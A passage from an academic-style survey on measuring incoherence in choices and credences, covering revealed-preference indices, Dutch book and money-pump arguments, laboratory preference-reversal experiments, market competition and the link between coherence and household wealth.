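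However, the example relies on Euclidean distance, a choice that Echenique concedes is arbitrary, though he considers it reasonable. If we instead add up the differences between the selves' spending shares, the total is 2 for every θ, because the whole budget always moves from one pair of goods to the other. The selves are then equally far apart in all three rows, but the indices still change. Raising θ shifts spending to goods 2 and 4, whose prices changed less, so the same change of mind costs the agent less. Exploitable loss therefore depends on both the agent's instability and the price changes that coincide with it.

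The indices can mislead even when they rank agents correctly. If θ is negative, the CCEI falls as the selves grow apart, but it falls by 0.038 when the distance goes from 1 to 1.1 and by only 0.012 when it goes from 1.3 to 1.4. Regressing the CCEI on income or schooling treats equal changes in the index as equal changes in coherence, which would be wrong here.

Echenique's second example, which doesn't need a distance, gives two shoppers, Alice and Bob, the two sets of tastes described earlier. Hyde spends 90 percent of the budget on good 2, and Jekyll spends 90 percent on good 1. Alice and Bob each shop ten times with a budget of 1, at prices that alternate between (1/3, 1) and (1/2, 1/2). Alice shops as Hyde in the first nine periods and as Jekyll in the tenth. Bob shops as Hyde in odd periods and as Jekyll in even ones. Alice's preferences are clearly more stable, yet both have a CCEI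 of 0.8.

We can calculate the other indices from three bundles. Hyde buys (0.3, 0.9) at the first prices and (0.2, 1.8) at the second, and Jekyll buys (1.8, 0.2) at the second. Jekyll's bundle would have cost 0.8 at the first prices, and Hyde's first bundle would have cost 0.6 at the second, so an adversary who swaps these two bundles gains 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 0.8 | 0.8 |
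| Money pump index of the worst cycle | 30% | 30% |
| Varian's index (sum of squares) | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Houtman-Maks index | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Minimum cost index | 10% | 50% |
| Total money pump, share of spending | 6% | 30% |

The adversary can make this swap five times with Bob but only once with Alice, because Jekyll shopped for her only once. The CCEI and the worst-cycle index don't reflect this difference because each depends on a single contradiction, and all the contradictory pairs are equally bad. The average of the money pump index over those pairs, a common choice in practice, is also 30 percent for both. Varian's index differs little between them. It assigns a slack of 0.4 to Jekyll's one purchase for Alice, and 0.2 to each of Hyde's five purchases for Bob.

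The total money pump adds up losses over the whole record, so this second objection doesn't apply to it. A researcher who wants to know how often an agent acts on conflicting preferences therefore has a good reason to prefer it to the CCEI. But the problem in the first example remains, because the total money pump also falls there as the selves grow apart.

A loss may also have nothing to do with unstable preferences. Lanier and colleagues showed that an adversary can exploit an agent that has one fixed utility function but always acts on last month's prices. Seror (2024), in *Semi-Parametric Approach to Behavioral Biases*, tested whether distorted perception could account for the contradictions in real data. He considered inattention, where people start from a default and adjust only partly, and salience, where whatever stands out gets too much weight. For each person, he looked for the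 strength of distortion that would make the underlying choices as coherent as possible. These distortions accounted for more than 99 percent of the contradictions in the Dutch investment experiment and in the supermarket data that Echenique, Lee and Shum used.

Some of this success comes from the method itself, which picks whatever distortion makes each person look most coherent. Still, Seror checked that random choices would violate GARP about as often on the corrected budgets as on the original ones, so the correction hadn't simply made the test easier. The results show that the same loss can fit someone who keeps changing her mind and someone who knows what she wants but misjudges her options, though they don't prove that the shoppers had stable preferences.

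### Does a smaller sure loss mean better beliefs?

Credences allow a different comparison, because we can check them against the truth. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, argued, as described earlier, for dividing the sure loss by the largest stake. In her 2019 book *Unsettled Thoughts*, she asked why being less incoherent should be better if perfect coherence is out of reach. She answers that the benefits of coherence come gradually. An agent that moves its credences straight towards the nearest coherent ones becomes less exploitable and more accurate with every step.

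Suppose Joshua has a credence of 0.2 that a coin will land heads and 0.2 that it will land tails. These sum to 0.4, so he faces a sure loss of 0.6. His Brier score, defined here as the sum of the two squared errors, is $0.2^2 + 0.8^2 = 0.68$ however the coin lands. If he raises both credences to 0.3, the sure loss falls to 0.4 and the Brier score to 0.58. If he raises both to 0.5, the sure loss is zero and the Brier score is 0.5.

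De Bona and Staffel proved more generally in 2017 that moving straight towards the nearest coherent credences improves accuracy whatever turns out to be true. Their result holds for any measure of inaccuracy that is continuous, convex and *strictly proper* and that adds up errors over claims, with "nearest" defined by the distance derived from that measure. A measure is strictly proper if a coherent agent always expects its own credences to score better than any others.

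Konek (2022), in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, objects that a smaller sure loss can go with worse decisions. His example is Joshua, a character from earlier work by Easwaran, Fitelson and Joyce. Joshua also knows that the coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, so his credence in heads was right all along and only his credence in tails was wrong. Now he has to choose between two options.

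| | If heads | If tails | Expected value at the true chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Option G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

With a credence of 0.2 in heads, Joshua chooses G, which is the better option. F looks better to anyone whose credence in heads is above 1/3, so at 0.5 he chooses F, which seems to be worth 3.5, while G seems to be worth 2.5. Removing all his sure loss has lowered his expected value by 0.8.

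This assumes that Joshua decides by his credence in heads. If he used his credence in tails instead, he would choose F both before and after the change. Konek takes this into account by scoring each credence separately. Moving both credences to 0.5 makes the decision based on heads worse and leaves the one based on tails unchanged. If Joshua raised only his credence in tails, to 0.8, he would also remove all his sure loss, and he would choose G whichever credence he used.

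The sure loss is zero after either change, so it gives Joshua no reason to prefer one to the other. Halfway through the changes, the sum-of-stakes rate is also the same, at 0.15, whether his credences are 0.35 in both heads and tails or 0.2 in heads and 0.5 in tails. But at the true chances, the expected Brier score is 0.545 for the first pair and 0.41 for the second, and lower is better.

Sure loss can even rank agents in the wrong order. An adversary can take 0.006 from someone with credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.794 in tails, but nothing from someone with credences of 0.5 in each. Yet at the true chances, the exploitable agent's expected payoff is at least as high as the other's in every choice between two options that depends on the coin, and higher in some. As Konek points out, a conspiracy theorist and an excellent forecaster may both be perfectly coherent.

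This doesn't refute Staffel's original claim, which concerns improvements that are guaranteed whatever the evidence. She also acknowledges that her theory doesn't tell people how to revise their credences. But we cannot use the size of a sure loss to judge how well someone's credences will guide decisions.

### Averaging over decisions

Konek's remedy is to replace sure loss with *guidance value*, which measures how far an agent's decisions fall short of the best available, on average over all the two-option decisions it might face. Each decision has a threshold $t$, the credence at which both options look equally good. In Joshua's choice it was 1/3. In suitable units, an agent that chooses wrongly loses $1-t$ if the claim is true and $t$ if it is false. Let $m(t)$ be the weight we give to decisions with threshold $t$, perhaps because they are common or because the agent cares about them.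 Then the average shortfall of a credence $x$ is

$$\int_x^1 (1-t)\,m(t)\,dt \ \text{ if the claim is true,}\qquad \int_0^x t\,m(t)\,dt \ \text{ if it is false.}$$

If all thresholds have the same weight, with $m(t) = 2$, these are $(1-x)^2$ and $x^2$, the Brier score. If $m(t) = 1/(t(1-t))$, they are $-\log x$ and $-\log(1-x)$, the logarithmic score, which gives more weight to decisions with thresholds near 0 and 1. The usual measures of accuracy therefore also measure how well credences guide decisions.

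By the Brier version of this measure, Joshua gains from moving to 0.5 and 0.5. At the true chances, the expected shortfall of his credence in heads rises from 0.16 to 0.25, but for tails it falls from 0.52 to 0.25. The change still makes some decisions worse, including the choice between F and G. The example therefore shows that reducing sure loss can make a particular decision worse, and that the best way to reduce it depends on what the agent knows, but not that Joshua would have been better off keeping his original credences.

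Konek also rebuilds Staffel's argument with guidance value in place of sure loss. For a claim and its negation, he proves that every incoherent agent can move its credences in some direction that is guaranteed to improve both its accuracy and its decisions, provided the measures of accuracy and guidance value weight thresholds similarly enough. The Brier and logarithmic scores meet this condition, but the logarithmic score and the spherical score, another common measure, are too different, and for credences of 0.9 and 0.2 no change guarantees an improvement on both. Konek says little in defense of the similarity condition, but Staffel's version also needs a disputed assumption, that measures of inaccuracy are convex.

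There is a tighter link between incoherence and accuracy, and it doesn't need convexity. For a strictly proper measure $S$ and credences $c$, consider the largest amount of accuracy that an agent could gain for certain by switching to other credences $q$. This amount equals the distance from coherence that De Bona and Staffel use:

$$\max_{q}\,\min_{w}\,\big[S(c,w)-S(q,w)\big] \;=\; \min_{p \text{ coherent}} \mathbb{E}_p\big[S(c,\cdot)-S(p,\cdot)\big].$$

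Here $w$ ranges over the possible situations and $\mathbb{E}_p$ is the average according to $p$. Joshua could lower his Brier score from 0.68 to 0.5 in every possible situation, a gain of 0.18. The squared distance from his credences to the nearest coherent ones is also $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.18$.

The left side of the equation is also an adversary's profit. If a market maker sets its prices by the score $S$, a trader who moves them from $c$ to $q$ earns $S(c,w) - S(q,w)$. With the logarithmic score, this is the arbitrage metric that Paleka and colleagues used for language models, and Joshua's value is 0.45. So if the bets are set up this way, exploitable loss is worth measuring, because it is the accuracy that an agent gives up for certain.

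An agent may be missing much more accuracy than the guaranteed gain. Given what Joshua knows about the coin, he can expect his Brier score to fall by 0.36 if he adopts the true chances, twice the guaranteed gain. A smaller guaranteed gain also doesn't mean that an agent is more accurate. Someone with credences of 0.9 in heads and 0.4 in tails forgoes a guaranteed gain of 0.045, while someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.6 forgoes only 0.005. Yet if the coin lands heads, the first agent is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.17 compared with 0.61. To call the second agent better in some respect, we have to assume that forgoing a larger guaranteed gain is a worse fault. That is plausible, since turning down a free hundred dollars seems more foolish than turning down a free dollar, but it is not part of the theorem.

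Another difficulty is that comparisons of this kind may depend on luck. Babic's *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* describes two agents with incoherent credences about a coin's bias who see the same toss and update in the same way. Which agent is more incoherent stays the same if the coin lands heads but reverses if it lands tails. The reversal requires that the agents update without rescaling their credences to sum to 1, since rescaling would remove this kind of incoherence. Babic directs the objection at the argument from accuracy and finds the argument from sure loss compelling.

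The conflict between coherence and quality also arises for choices. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* compares two rules for buying a car.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

The first rule is to buy the cheapest car and look at safety only if prices are equal. This rule is coherent, but a buyer who followed it would give up any amount of safety to save a dollar. The second rule is to ignore price differences under $1,000 and compare safety instead. A buyer who followed it would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, so an adversary could run a money pump against them. Most people would still rather choose a car by the second rule. A rule that put a fixed dollar value on each safety star could be coherent and better than both, but it would take more work to apply.

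### Incoherent agents that lose nothing

Some agents do not fit any single utility function because their preferences are *incomplete*, meaning that for some pairs of options they neither prefer one nor are indifferent. Suppose someone has to choose between a job at home for $50,000 and a job abroad, and prefers neither. If the two jobs had equal utility for her, any raise for the job at home would make her prefer it, but a raise of $1,000 doesn't.

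This seems to make her exploitable. Suppose she has the job at home with the raise, which pays $51,000. An adversary offers to swap it for the job abroad, and she may accept, since she doesn't prefer the job she has. The adversary then offers her the job at home for $50,000, and if she accepts that too, she has lost $1,000.

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is the most extensive attempt to show with money pumps that rational agents maximize expected utility. He first argues that preferences must be complete, then uses completeness to argue for the other requirements. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that an agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Once the woman has given up $51,000 at home, she refuses $50,000 at home. She never has to act against a preference,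 because she has none between the job abroad and the lower offer. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Petersen later formalized a rule of this kind and proved that it protects such agents from every money pump.

Thornley also argues more broadly that writers on AI safety have often wrongly cited theorems as showing that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to choose strategies that are worse than another available one. The best known of these theorems, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, states that an agent's preferences fit expected utility maximization exactly when they satisfy four axioms, one of which is completeness. The theorem isn't about losses, so showing that violating an axiom leads to a loss requires further assumptions about how the agent behaves over a series of choices.

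Following the rule doesn't make the woman's preferences complete, because her choices still don't follow a single ranking of the options. Within one series of offers, once she follows the rule, she acts as if the job abroad were better than $50,000 at home. But if she had started with the job abroad and no history, she might have taken $50,000 at home.

An observer who records an agent's choices separately would get the wrong result. Suppose the agent once chooses the job at home for $50,000 over the job abroad, and another time chooses the job abroad over the job at home for $51,000. A test that treats these choices as preferences would show a contradiction worth $1,000, though no adversary could collect that money if she follows Thornley's rule. The wider the gap in her preferences, the larger this imaginary loss. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean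 Utilities* (2025) similarly argues that forcing a choice between incomparable options when collecting data for machine learning can make a fully rational agent look less than rational.

Cyclic preferences are harder to defend. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If the agent looks only at the current offer, an adversary can lead it round the cycle any number of times, charging a fee each time. An agent that knows which trades will be offered can see that they lead back to the start and refuse the first one.

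Agents that plan ahead can avoid this pump, but other pumps work against them. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes one that works roughly as follows. The adversary announces three offers in advance. The agent can pay a small fee and get A immediately. If it declines, it can have B for free. If it declines again, it can choose between A and C for free.

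The agent reasons backwards from the last step, where it would choose C over A. The second step is therefore a choice between B and C, and it would take B. That makes the first step a choice between B and A with a fee. If the fee is small enough, the agent pays it to get A, which it could have had for free by declining twice.

An agent can still escape by making a plan and keeping to it. It decides at the start to decline twice and take A, and at the last step it takes A even though it would rather have C. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* defends this response by saying that an agent with cyclic tastes in pizza toppings can refuse to go round the cycle, though it will sometimes choose a topping it likes less. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson replies that the problems with such resoluteness become apparent once one spells it out in detail. One difficulty is that if an agent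 reliably takes A when C is also available, an observer has less reason to think that it prefers C.

The same three preferences can lead to three different losses, which matters more for measurement than who is right about rationality. An agent that looks only at the current offer pays repeatedly, one that plans by working backwards pays once, and one that sticks to its plan pays nothing. Exploitable loss therefore depends on how an agent handles a series of offers as well as on its preferences. Some philosophers have also argued that an infinite series of offers can exploit agents that maximize expected utility. Gustafsson replies that such agents avoid this if they use foresight.

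These defences protect an agent only in future trades. The agent in the running example has already overpaid for its bundles, and refusing further offers will not get the money back. A money pump index computed from past purchases is therefore better evidence of an actual loss than one computed from hypothetical choices.

### Comparing agents without a single number

Echenique suspects that people can be irrational in too many ways for one number to capture. Ribeiro, in *Comparative Rationality*, proposes to compare agents directly and accept that some comparisons have no answer. Suppose two agents choose from the same menus. The first is at least as coherent as the second if the second's choices are incoherent on every subset of the menus where the first's are.

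In his example, friends in a bar say what they would order from various selections of three beers. We can call three of the friends Carla, Dan and Eva.

| Beers on offer | Carla | Dan | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a | a | a |
| a, b | a | b | a |
| b, c | c | c | b |
| a, c | c | c | c |

All three choose a when every beer is available but c when only a and c are. This is Carla's only contradiction. Dan also chooses b over a, which again contradicts his choice from the full menu. Eva's choices from pairs form a cycle, with a over b, b over c and c over a. Carla is therefore more coherent than both Dan and Eva. Neither Dan nor Eva is more coherent than the other, because each has a contradiction the other lacks.

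Indices can miss these differences. The Houtman-Maks index is 3/4 for all three friends, because discarding one choice from each makes the rest coherent. The swaps index is 0.25 for Carla, 0.25 for Eva and 0.5 for Dan, so it does not separate Carla from Eva, and it ranks two people whom the criterion leaves unranked. When Ribeiro applied the criterion to data from a choice experiment, each existing index conflicted with at least 20 percent of the criterion's comparisons. He also constructed new indices that are always consistent with the criterion. One of them, a variant of the Houtman-Maks index, sorted the participants into 64 levels of coherence, compared with 6 for the original.

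The same criterion also ranks Alice and Bob if we apply it to purchases and GARP. Alice has five contradictory pairs, each consisting of her purchase in period 10 and one from an odd period. Bob bought the same bundles in those periods, so he has the same five contradictions and twenty more. Alice is therefore more coherent, whatever price we put on each contradiction. In the example with four goods, every agent has the same single contradiction, so the criterion ranks them all as equal however far apart their selves are.

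The criterion avoids the problems with prices by ignoring the amounts at stake. If agents A and B share a contradiction that costs A half its budget and B only a cent, and B has one more contradiction that also costs it a cent, then A counts as more coherent. The total money pump gives the opposite ranking.

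## Whether real adversaries collect the loss

To collect the whole exploitable loss, an adversary has to know the agent's preferences and find the right trades, and the agent has to accept every trade. Economists have tried to collect such losses from volunteers, mostly by exploiting an inconsistency called preference reversal.

### Money pumps in the laboratory

A typical experiment uses two bets. The safe bet wins $4 with a chance of 35/36 and otherwise loses $1. The long shot wins $16 with a chance of 11/36 and otherwise loses $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people would rather play the safe bet, yet they ask a higher minimum price to sell the long shot.

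Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, describes how Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien turned preference reversals into a money pump in 1985. Suppose a subject prefers a safe bet to a long shot, but prices the safe bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. The experimenter sells the subject the long shot for $5, swaps it for the safe bet, and buys the safe bet back for $3, which leaves the subject with no bet and $2 less.

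Subjects started with $7, chose between the bets in six pairs and priced all twelve bets. The experimenters did not mention a money pump to the first group, but reserved the right to make any trade consistent with the subjects' answers. They then ran the pump once, for real money, on every pair in which a subject had reversed, and repeated the session. A second group did the same tasks without the pump.

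| | Reversals per subject, first run | Reversals per subject, second run | Average price gap, first run | Average price gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the pump | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Without the pump | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |

The experimenter gains the price gap from each reversal, so multiplying the gap by the number of reversals gives a rough figure for the loss per subject. This loss fell by 64 percent, from about $8 in the first run, around the size of the initial stake, to about $3 in the second. In the group without the pump, the amount an adversary could have taken fell by 37 percent, from about $9 to $6, so practice alone may explain a good part of the improvement.

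Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig describe the same experiment differently in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*. They report that arbitrage (the experimenters' trades) cut the cost of each reversal by 39 percent but did not make reversals rarer. Their figure matches a comparison between the two groups over both runs, while Braga compares the first run with the second. The people who faced the pump reversed more often than the others at the start, so their reversals could fall sharply between runs without their total being lower than the other group's.

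One questionable step in the pump is that subjects named the lowest price at which they would sell a bet, and the experimenters then made them buy at that price. People usually demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Someone who would sell the long shot for $5 might pay only $3.50 for it, and an adversary limited to trades this person would accept could take 50 cents instead of $2. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien therefore repeated the experiment with a different way of asking for prices, which didn't tell subjects to state a selling price, and got much the same results. Still, computing a money pump from selling prices alone risks overstating the loss.

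### How soon people stop paying

In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu reduced the experiment to the money pump. Their 83 subjects saw one pair of bets at a time, said which they preferred and gave a "fair" price for each. They knew they would have to make any trade that followed from their answers. If the answers were inconsistent, the experimenters ran the pump once and asked about the same pair again, repeating this until the subject gave consistent answers, and then moved on to the next pair.

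The 29 people who reversed on the first pair needed an average of 1.7 rounds of losses before they stopped. We can also use Braga's figures to separate, for each later pair, the people who had already lost money from those who had not.

| Share who reversed | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had already lost money | | 5 of 29 | 1 of 40 |
| Had not yet lost money | 29 of 83 | 11 of 54 | 6 of 43 |

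On the second pair, the two groups reversed about equally often, at 17 and 20 percent. This comparison probably understates the learning, because everyone in the first group had been inconsistent to begin with. By the third pair the difference was clear, at 2.5 against 14 percent.

Later experiments found similar learning. In a 2003 experiment by Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren, the reversal rate started at 33 percent. According to Arkes and colleagues, it halved after three rounds of arbitrage and was below 5 percent after the ninth. In a 2007 experiment by Cherry and Shogren, only 2 of 54 participants still reversed after three rounds. People may not need to lose money to learn. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reports that Cherry and Shogren got the same effects by explaining money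 pumps to subjects with hypothetical examples.

An agent that learns quickly limits its total loss. If a pump takes $2 a round and the agent stops after an average of 1.7 rounds, the adversary collects an average of $3.40, however many rounds it had planned. The index measured at the start would correctly give the loss from one round, but multiplying it by the number of future opportunities would overstate the total loss.

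The trades also change the agent being measured. In the 2003 study, people mainly changed by putting lower prices on the long shot. Their new prices carried over to hypothetical choices about environmental experiences, such as seeing a grizzly bear, where no one could exploit them. Anyone who measures incoherence by trading against an agent should report the loss for each round separately, because an average over all rounds combines the agent's behavior before and after it learned.

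A loss of zero in the last round also doesn't mean that the agent now has coherent preferences. Chu and Chu never let anyone play the bets, so their subjects gained nothing by reporting their preferences accurately. Someone could have avoided the money pump by naming the same price for every bet, without thinking about the bets at all.

### Learning when nobody runs the pump

Most people never get the chance to learn consistency from being money-pumped. Loomes and colleagues point out that transparent money pumps are rare outside confidence tricks, and that people probably avoid those by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, rather than by making their preferences consistent. So it matters whether ordinary trading also removes the inconsistency.

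James Cox and David Grether seemed to find in 1996 that repeated auctions reduce the usual preference reversal, in which people choose a safe bet but ask a higher price for a long shot. Their subjects bid to sell each bet in five auctions, where the lowest bidder sold at the second-lowest price. Of the people who chose the safe bet, 75 percent asked more for the long shot in the first auction, but only 28 percent did in the fifth. Among those who chose the long shot, the share who asked more for the safe bet rose from 8 to 33 percent.

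These auctions may have changed people's prices without helping them discover what the bets were worth to them. Sellers tend to move their next price towards the last market price, which was the second-lowest of five asking prices and so usually below what most of the sellers asked. The prices of long shots have further to fall because people disagree more about them. When Loomes and colleagues controlled for this effect, repeated trading still narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, but it did not reduce preference reversals.

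Experience with the bets may correct preference reversals better than losses to an adversary do. In *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal*, Kim and Hoffman (2015) let subjects watch the lotteries being played before making any decisions, and the reversals disappeared without any losses to an adversary.

Some reversals may also be random mistakes. In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz reanalysed earlier experiments and found that when payments rewarded honest answers, a model of stable preferences with occasional errors fitted the data as well as any model could. An adversary who sees such errors before trading can profit from them, but can't count on the agent repeating them.

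### When adversaries compete

An adversary in a laboratory has no competitors, but a real one may. Suppose a woman wants in January to lock her savings away until December, but in June wants them back. If there is only one bank, it can charge her to lock the account and again to unlock it, leaving her with her original savings minus two fees. If several banks compete, each can win her business by charging slightly less, until the fees only cover the banks' costs, or fall to zero if the service costs nothing to provide.

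Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in a competitive equilibrium no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she owns. The result holds for any preferences that are separable over time and any beliefs, right or wrong, that consumers have about their own later behavior. A monopolist could exploit the same consumers, so the absence of such losses in a competitive market is no evidence that the people trading in it are coherent.

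The result is less comforting when trading is costly. *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson 2004), an earlier version of the paper, concludes that Dutch books are then plausible only if people misjudge their own future behaviour. If the woman with the savings knows in January that she will unlock the account in June, she has no reason to pay for the lock. If she wrongly expects to leave it locked, she pays both transaction costs. Under competition nobody profits from her mistake, so she loses more than any adversary gains.

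The theorem also rules out only one kind of harm, trading that leaves the woman with strictly less than she had. She may still spend her savings in June and regret it in December. Laibson and Yariv note that unusual preferences change market outcomes but do not lead to Dutch books.

In *Money Pumps in the Market*, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008) reach a less reassuring conclusion about consumers who look at one previous buyer of a lottery and buy it themselves if that person did well. Suppose a lottery gains 1 with 90 percent probability and loses 20 otherwise. It loses 1.1 on average, but nine out of ten consumers see a winner and buy. The seller can make the rare loss as large as buyers can pay without deterring any more consumers.

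Rubinstein and Spiegler show that a market can do the same through speculation in an asset with no intrinsic value. The rule could feed a bubble. While the price is rising, earlier buyers have done well, so new buyers follow them.

The two results differ because the consumers make different mistakes. In Laibson and Yariv's model, people can be wrong about their own future behavior, and competition removes the profit from trading with them. Rubinstein and Spiegler's buyers are wrong about what they are buying. A rival who offers a better lottery can't easily win them over, because they judge each lottery by a single outcome.

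These buyers are not necessarily incoherent, either. Someone who sees one winner and becomes certain of winning has a credence of 1 in a gain and 0 in a loss, which obeys the laws of probability. No Dutch book exists against her, because she might win, so she would score as perfectly coherent on an index of sure loss. A firm could still take most of her money over time. The exploitable loss can thus overestimate what people lose, because they learn or adversaries compete, and can also greatly underestimate it, because it leaves out losses that are very likely but not certain.

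### Losses without an adversary

Inconsistent prices cost much less when nobody is trying to exploit them. In many preference reversal experiments, the subject states a price for each bet and then gets a random offer. The subject sells if the offer is at least as high as the stated price, and otherwise plays the bet. Suppose the long shot is worth $3 to someone who prices it at $5, and that offers are spread evenly between $0 and $10. The mistake matters only if the offer falls between $3 and $5, which happens a fifth of the time. The person then turns down $4 on average for a bet worth $3, so the expected loss is 20 cents, compared with $2 from the money pump described earlier.

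In general, if the bet is worth $c$, the stated price is $v$ and offers range evenly from 0 to $R$, where $R$ is at least as large as $v$, the expected loss is

$$\frac{(v-c)^2}{2R}.$$

Halving the error cuts the loss in a random environment to a quarter but only halves the amount an adversary can take. Small inconsistencies therefore cause much less loss in a random environment than against an adversary.

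Glenn Harrison estimated in 1994 that the inconsistent answers in one such experiment cost subjects an average of 0.64 cents per decision, or about 12 cents if the decision was the one out of 18 that counted. He concluded that they had hardly any reason to think harder. Braga objects that Harrison probably computed only the smallest loss consistent with the answers. Nobody can observe what the long shot is worth to a subject, and if the error is twice as large as it appears, the loss is four times as large. Even that larger loss would be well below what an adversary could take.

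Arkes and colleagues looked for evidence that incoherence harms people outside such experiments. They searched for studies of money pumps and Dutch books that mentioned transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. None of the 107 articles they found described anyone continually exploiting a person through a cycle of three or more options. A search on preference reversal and the rule it breaks produced 1,036 articles, but only four, the arbitrage experiments described above, tested whether the inconsistency cost people money. Arkes and colleagues also asked roughly 1,000 researchers for examples of incoherence making people poorer, sicker or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one new study deserved a closer look. In that study, people divided money between bets in a way that broke the laws of probability, but the bets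 were hypothetical.

As they acknowledge, a lack of evidence that incoherence causes losses is not evidence that it causes none. Almost no one had looked, perhaps because researchers thought the answer was obvious. Their search terms also left out GARP and the indices based on it.

They cite two studies in which coherence brought no benefit. One tested more than 800 people on 72 problems and found that those who violated expected utility theory and were inconsistent over time earned more on average, even after controlling for their attitude to risk. In the other, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer, and checked whether each person's probabilities were consistent with one another and how close they were to the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most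 consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

The screening study is weak evidence that incoherent beliefs are harmless. With 125 people, a result of zero is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.17 in either direction. The men's beliefs about the pros and cons also did not explain whether they reported having taken the test. If beliefs had no visible effect on the decision, the study had little chance of finding harm from inconsistent beliefs.

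Incoherence can even be useful. Arkes and colleagues describe a model by Houston, McNamara and Steer of an animal that must find food in winter without being caught by a predator. Over a wide range of energy reserves, the animal survives best if it prefers feeding place B to A, C to B, and A to C. Anyone who could charge the animal for moving could exploit this cycle, but nobody in the wild does so.

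### Coherence and household wealth

The best evidence on the other side comes from the Dutch investment experiment mentioned earlier. The participants belonged to a panel that regularly reports its income and property, so Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2011), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, could compare each household's wealth with the CCEI of the person who managed its finances. Among 566 households with similar income, age, education and family structure, a CCEI one standard deviation higher went with about 16 percent more wealth. If wealth and CCEI were unrelated, a link at least this strong would appear about 3 percent of the time. The difference was 19 percent among households whose financial manager was at least 35. The published version, *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), reports a range of 15 to 19 percent.

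The estimate changed little when Choi and colleagues also controlled for people's risk tolerance and their scores on a personality test of conscientiousness. Among the 377 households with data on income from earlier years, controlling for that income weakened the link slightly but did not remove it. Housing may partly explain the link. A CCEI one standard deviation higher was associated with a 5 percentage point higher chance of owning a home, and Dutch tax rules strongly favoured homeowners.

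A simple comparison does not show the link. When Choi and colleagues split the households at the median CCEI for their age, the more coherent half owned only €4,260 more on average, in a sample with a mean of about €164,000, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 16 percent therefore depends on how well the researchers adjusted for other differences between households. The main analysis also used the logarithm of wealth, which excluded 74 households whose debts exceeded their assets, so if incoherence leads some people into serious debt, the estimate leaves them out. When the researchers analyzed wealth in euros instead, for those aged 35 and over, the result was less certain, with a p-value of 0.058.

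Choi and colleagues did not measure intelligence, so they cannot rule out that people who are good with numbers both score higher on the experiment and manage money better. Causation could also run the other way, if financial worries make people choose less carefully. However, Nitsch and colleagues found that a single CCEI is a noisy measure of a person's lasting coherence. Random noise usually makes an association look weaker than it is, so the true association could be larger than 16 percent.

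The wealth study and the review by Arkes and colleagues can both be right. The CCEI may be a sign of how carefully someone handles money in general, even if incoherent choices do not make people poorer and no one is trading against them. A bank might then reasonably use the index to predict which customers will run into difficulty. But the 16 percent is not an estimate of what incoherence costs a household, and we cannot calculate that cost from what an adversary could have extracted in the experiment, where each point was worth 25 cents.

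## Measuring a bounded agent against a bounded adversary

In the laboratory money pumps, experimenters could find a profitable trade in seconds by comparing two of a subject's answers. Some incoherent credences are much harder to exploit because finding the trade takes more computation than anyone can do.

Suppose we ask an agent for the digit of π in decimal place $10^{100}$, which is far beyond the reach of any computer. The agent has no reason to favour any digit, so it gives each of the ten a credence of 0.1, which seems sensible. But the digit follows from the definition of π and is the same in every possible situation, so the laws of probability require a credence of 1 in the true digit and 0 in the other nine. An adversary that somehow knew the digit could buy a bet on it from the agent for 0.1 and collect 1, a sure gain of 0.9 per unit staked. The agent's incoherence on this measure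 is therefore 0.9, close to the maximum of 1, which an agent gets for being certain of a wrong digit.

On average, the sensible agent does no better than an agent that picks a digit at random and is certain of it. The guesser scores 0 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, for an average of 0.9. The largest-stake rate doesn't separate the two either, because both average 1.8. The squared distance from the truth does separate them, because it is 0.9 for the sensible agent and averages 1.8 for the guesser.

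### Treating mathematical uncertainty as incoherence

In 1967 the statistician L. J. Savage pointed out that someone who had to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to satisfy the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He wanted a theory that allowed for the cost of thinking, but suspected it would lead to a paradox. Seidenfeld and colleagues discuss three ways to respond.

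One proposal for bounded agents is to weaken the laws of probability to demand less logical knowledge, for example by letting an agent give different credences to logically equivalent statements. Two objections to such proposals are that the limits of a real person's reasoning need not match any set of weakened laws, and that the proposals do not explain how the agent should make decisions. The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested letting the agent decide which possibilities to consider, but it is then unclear what difference remains between coherent and incoherent credences.

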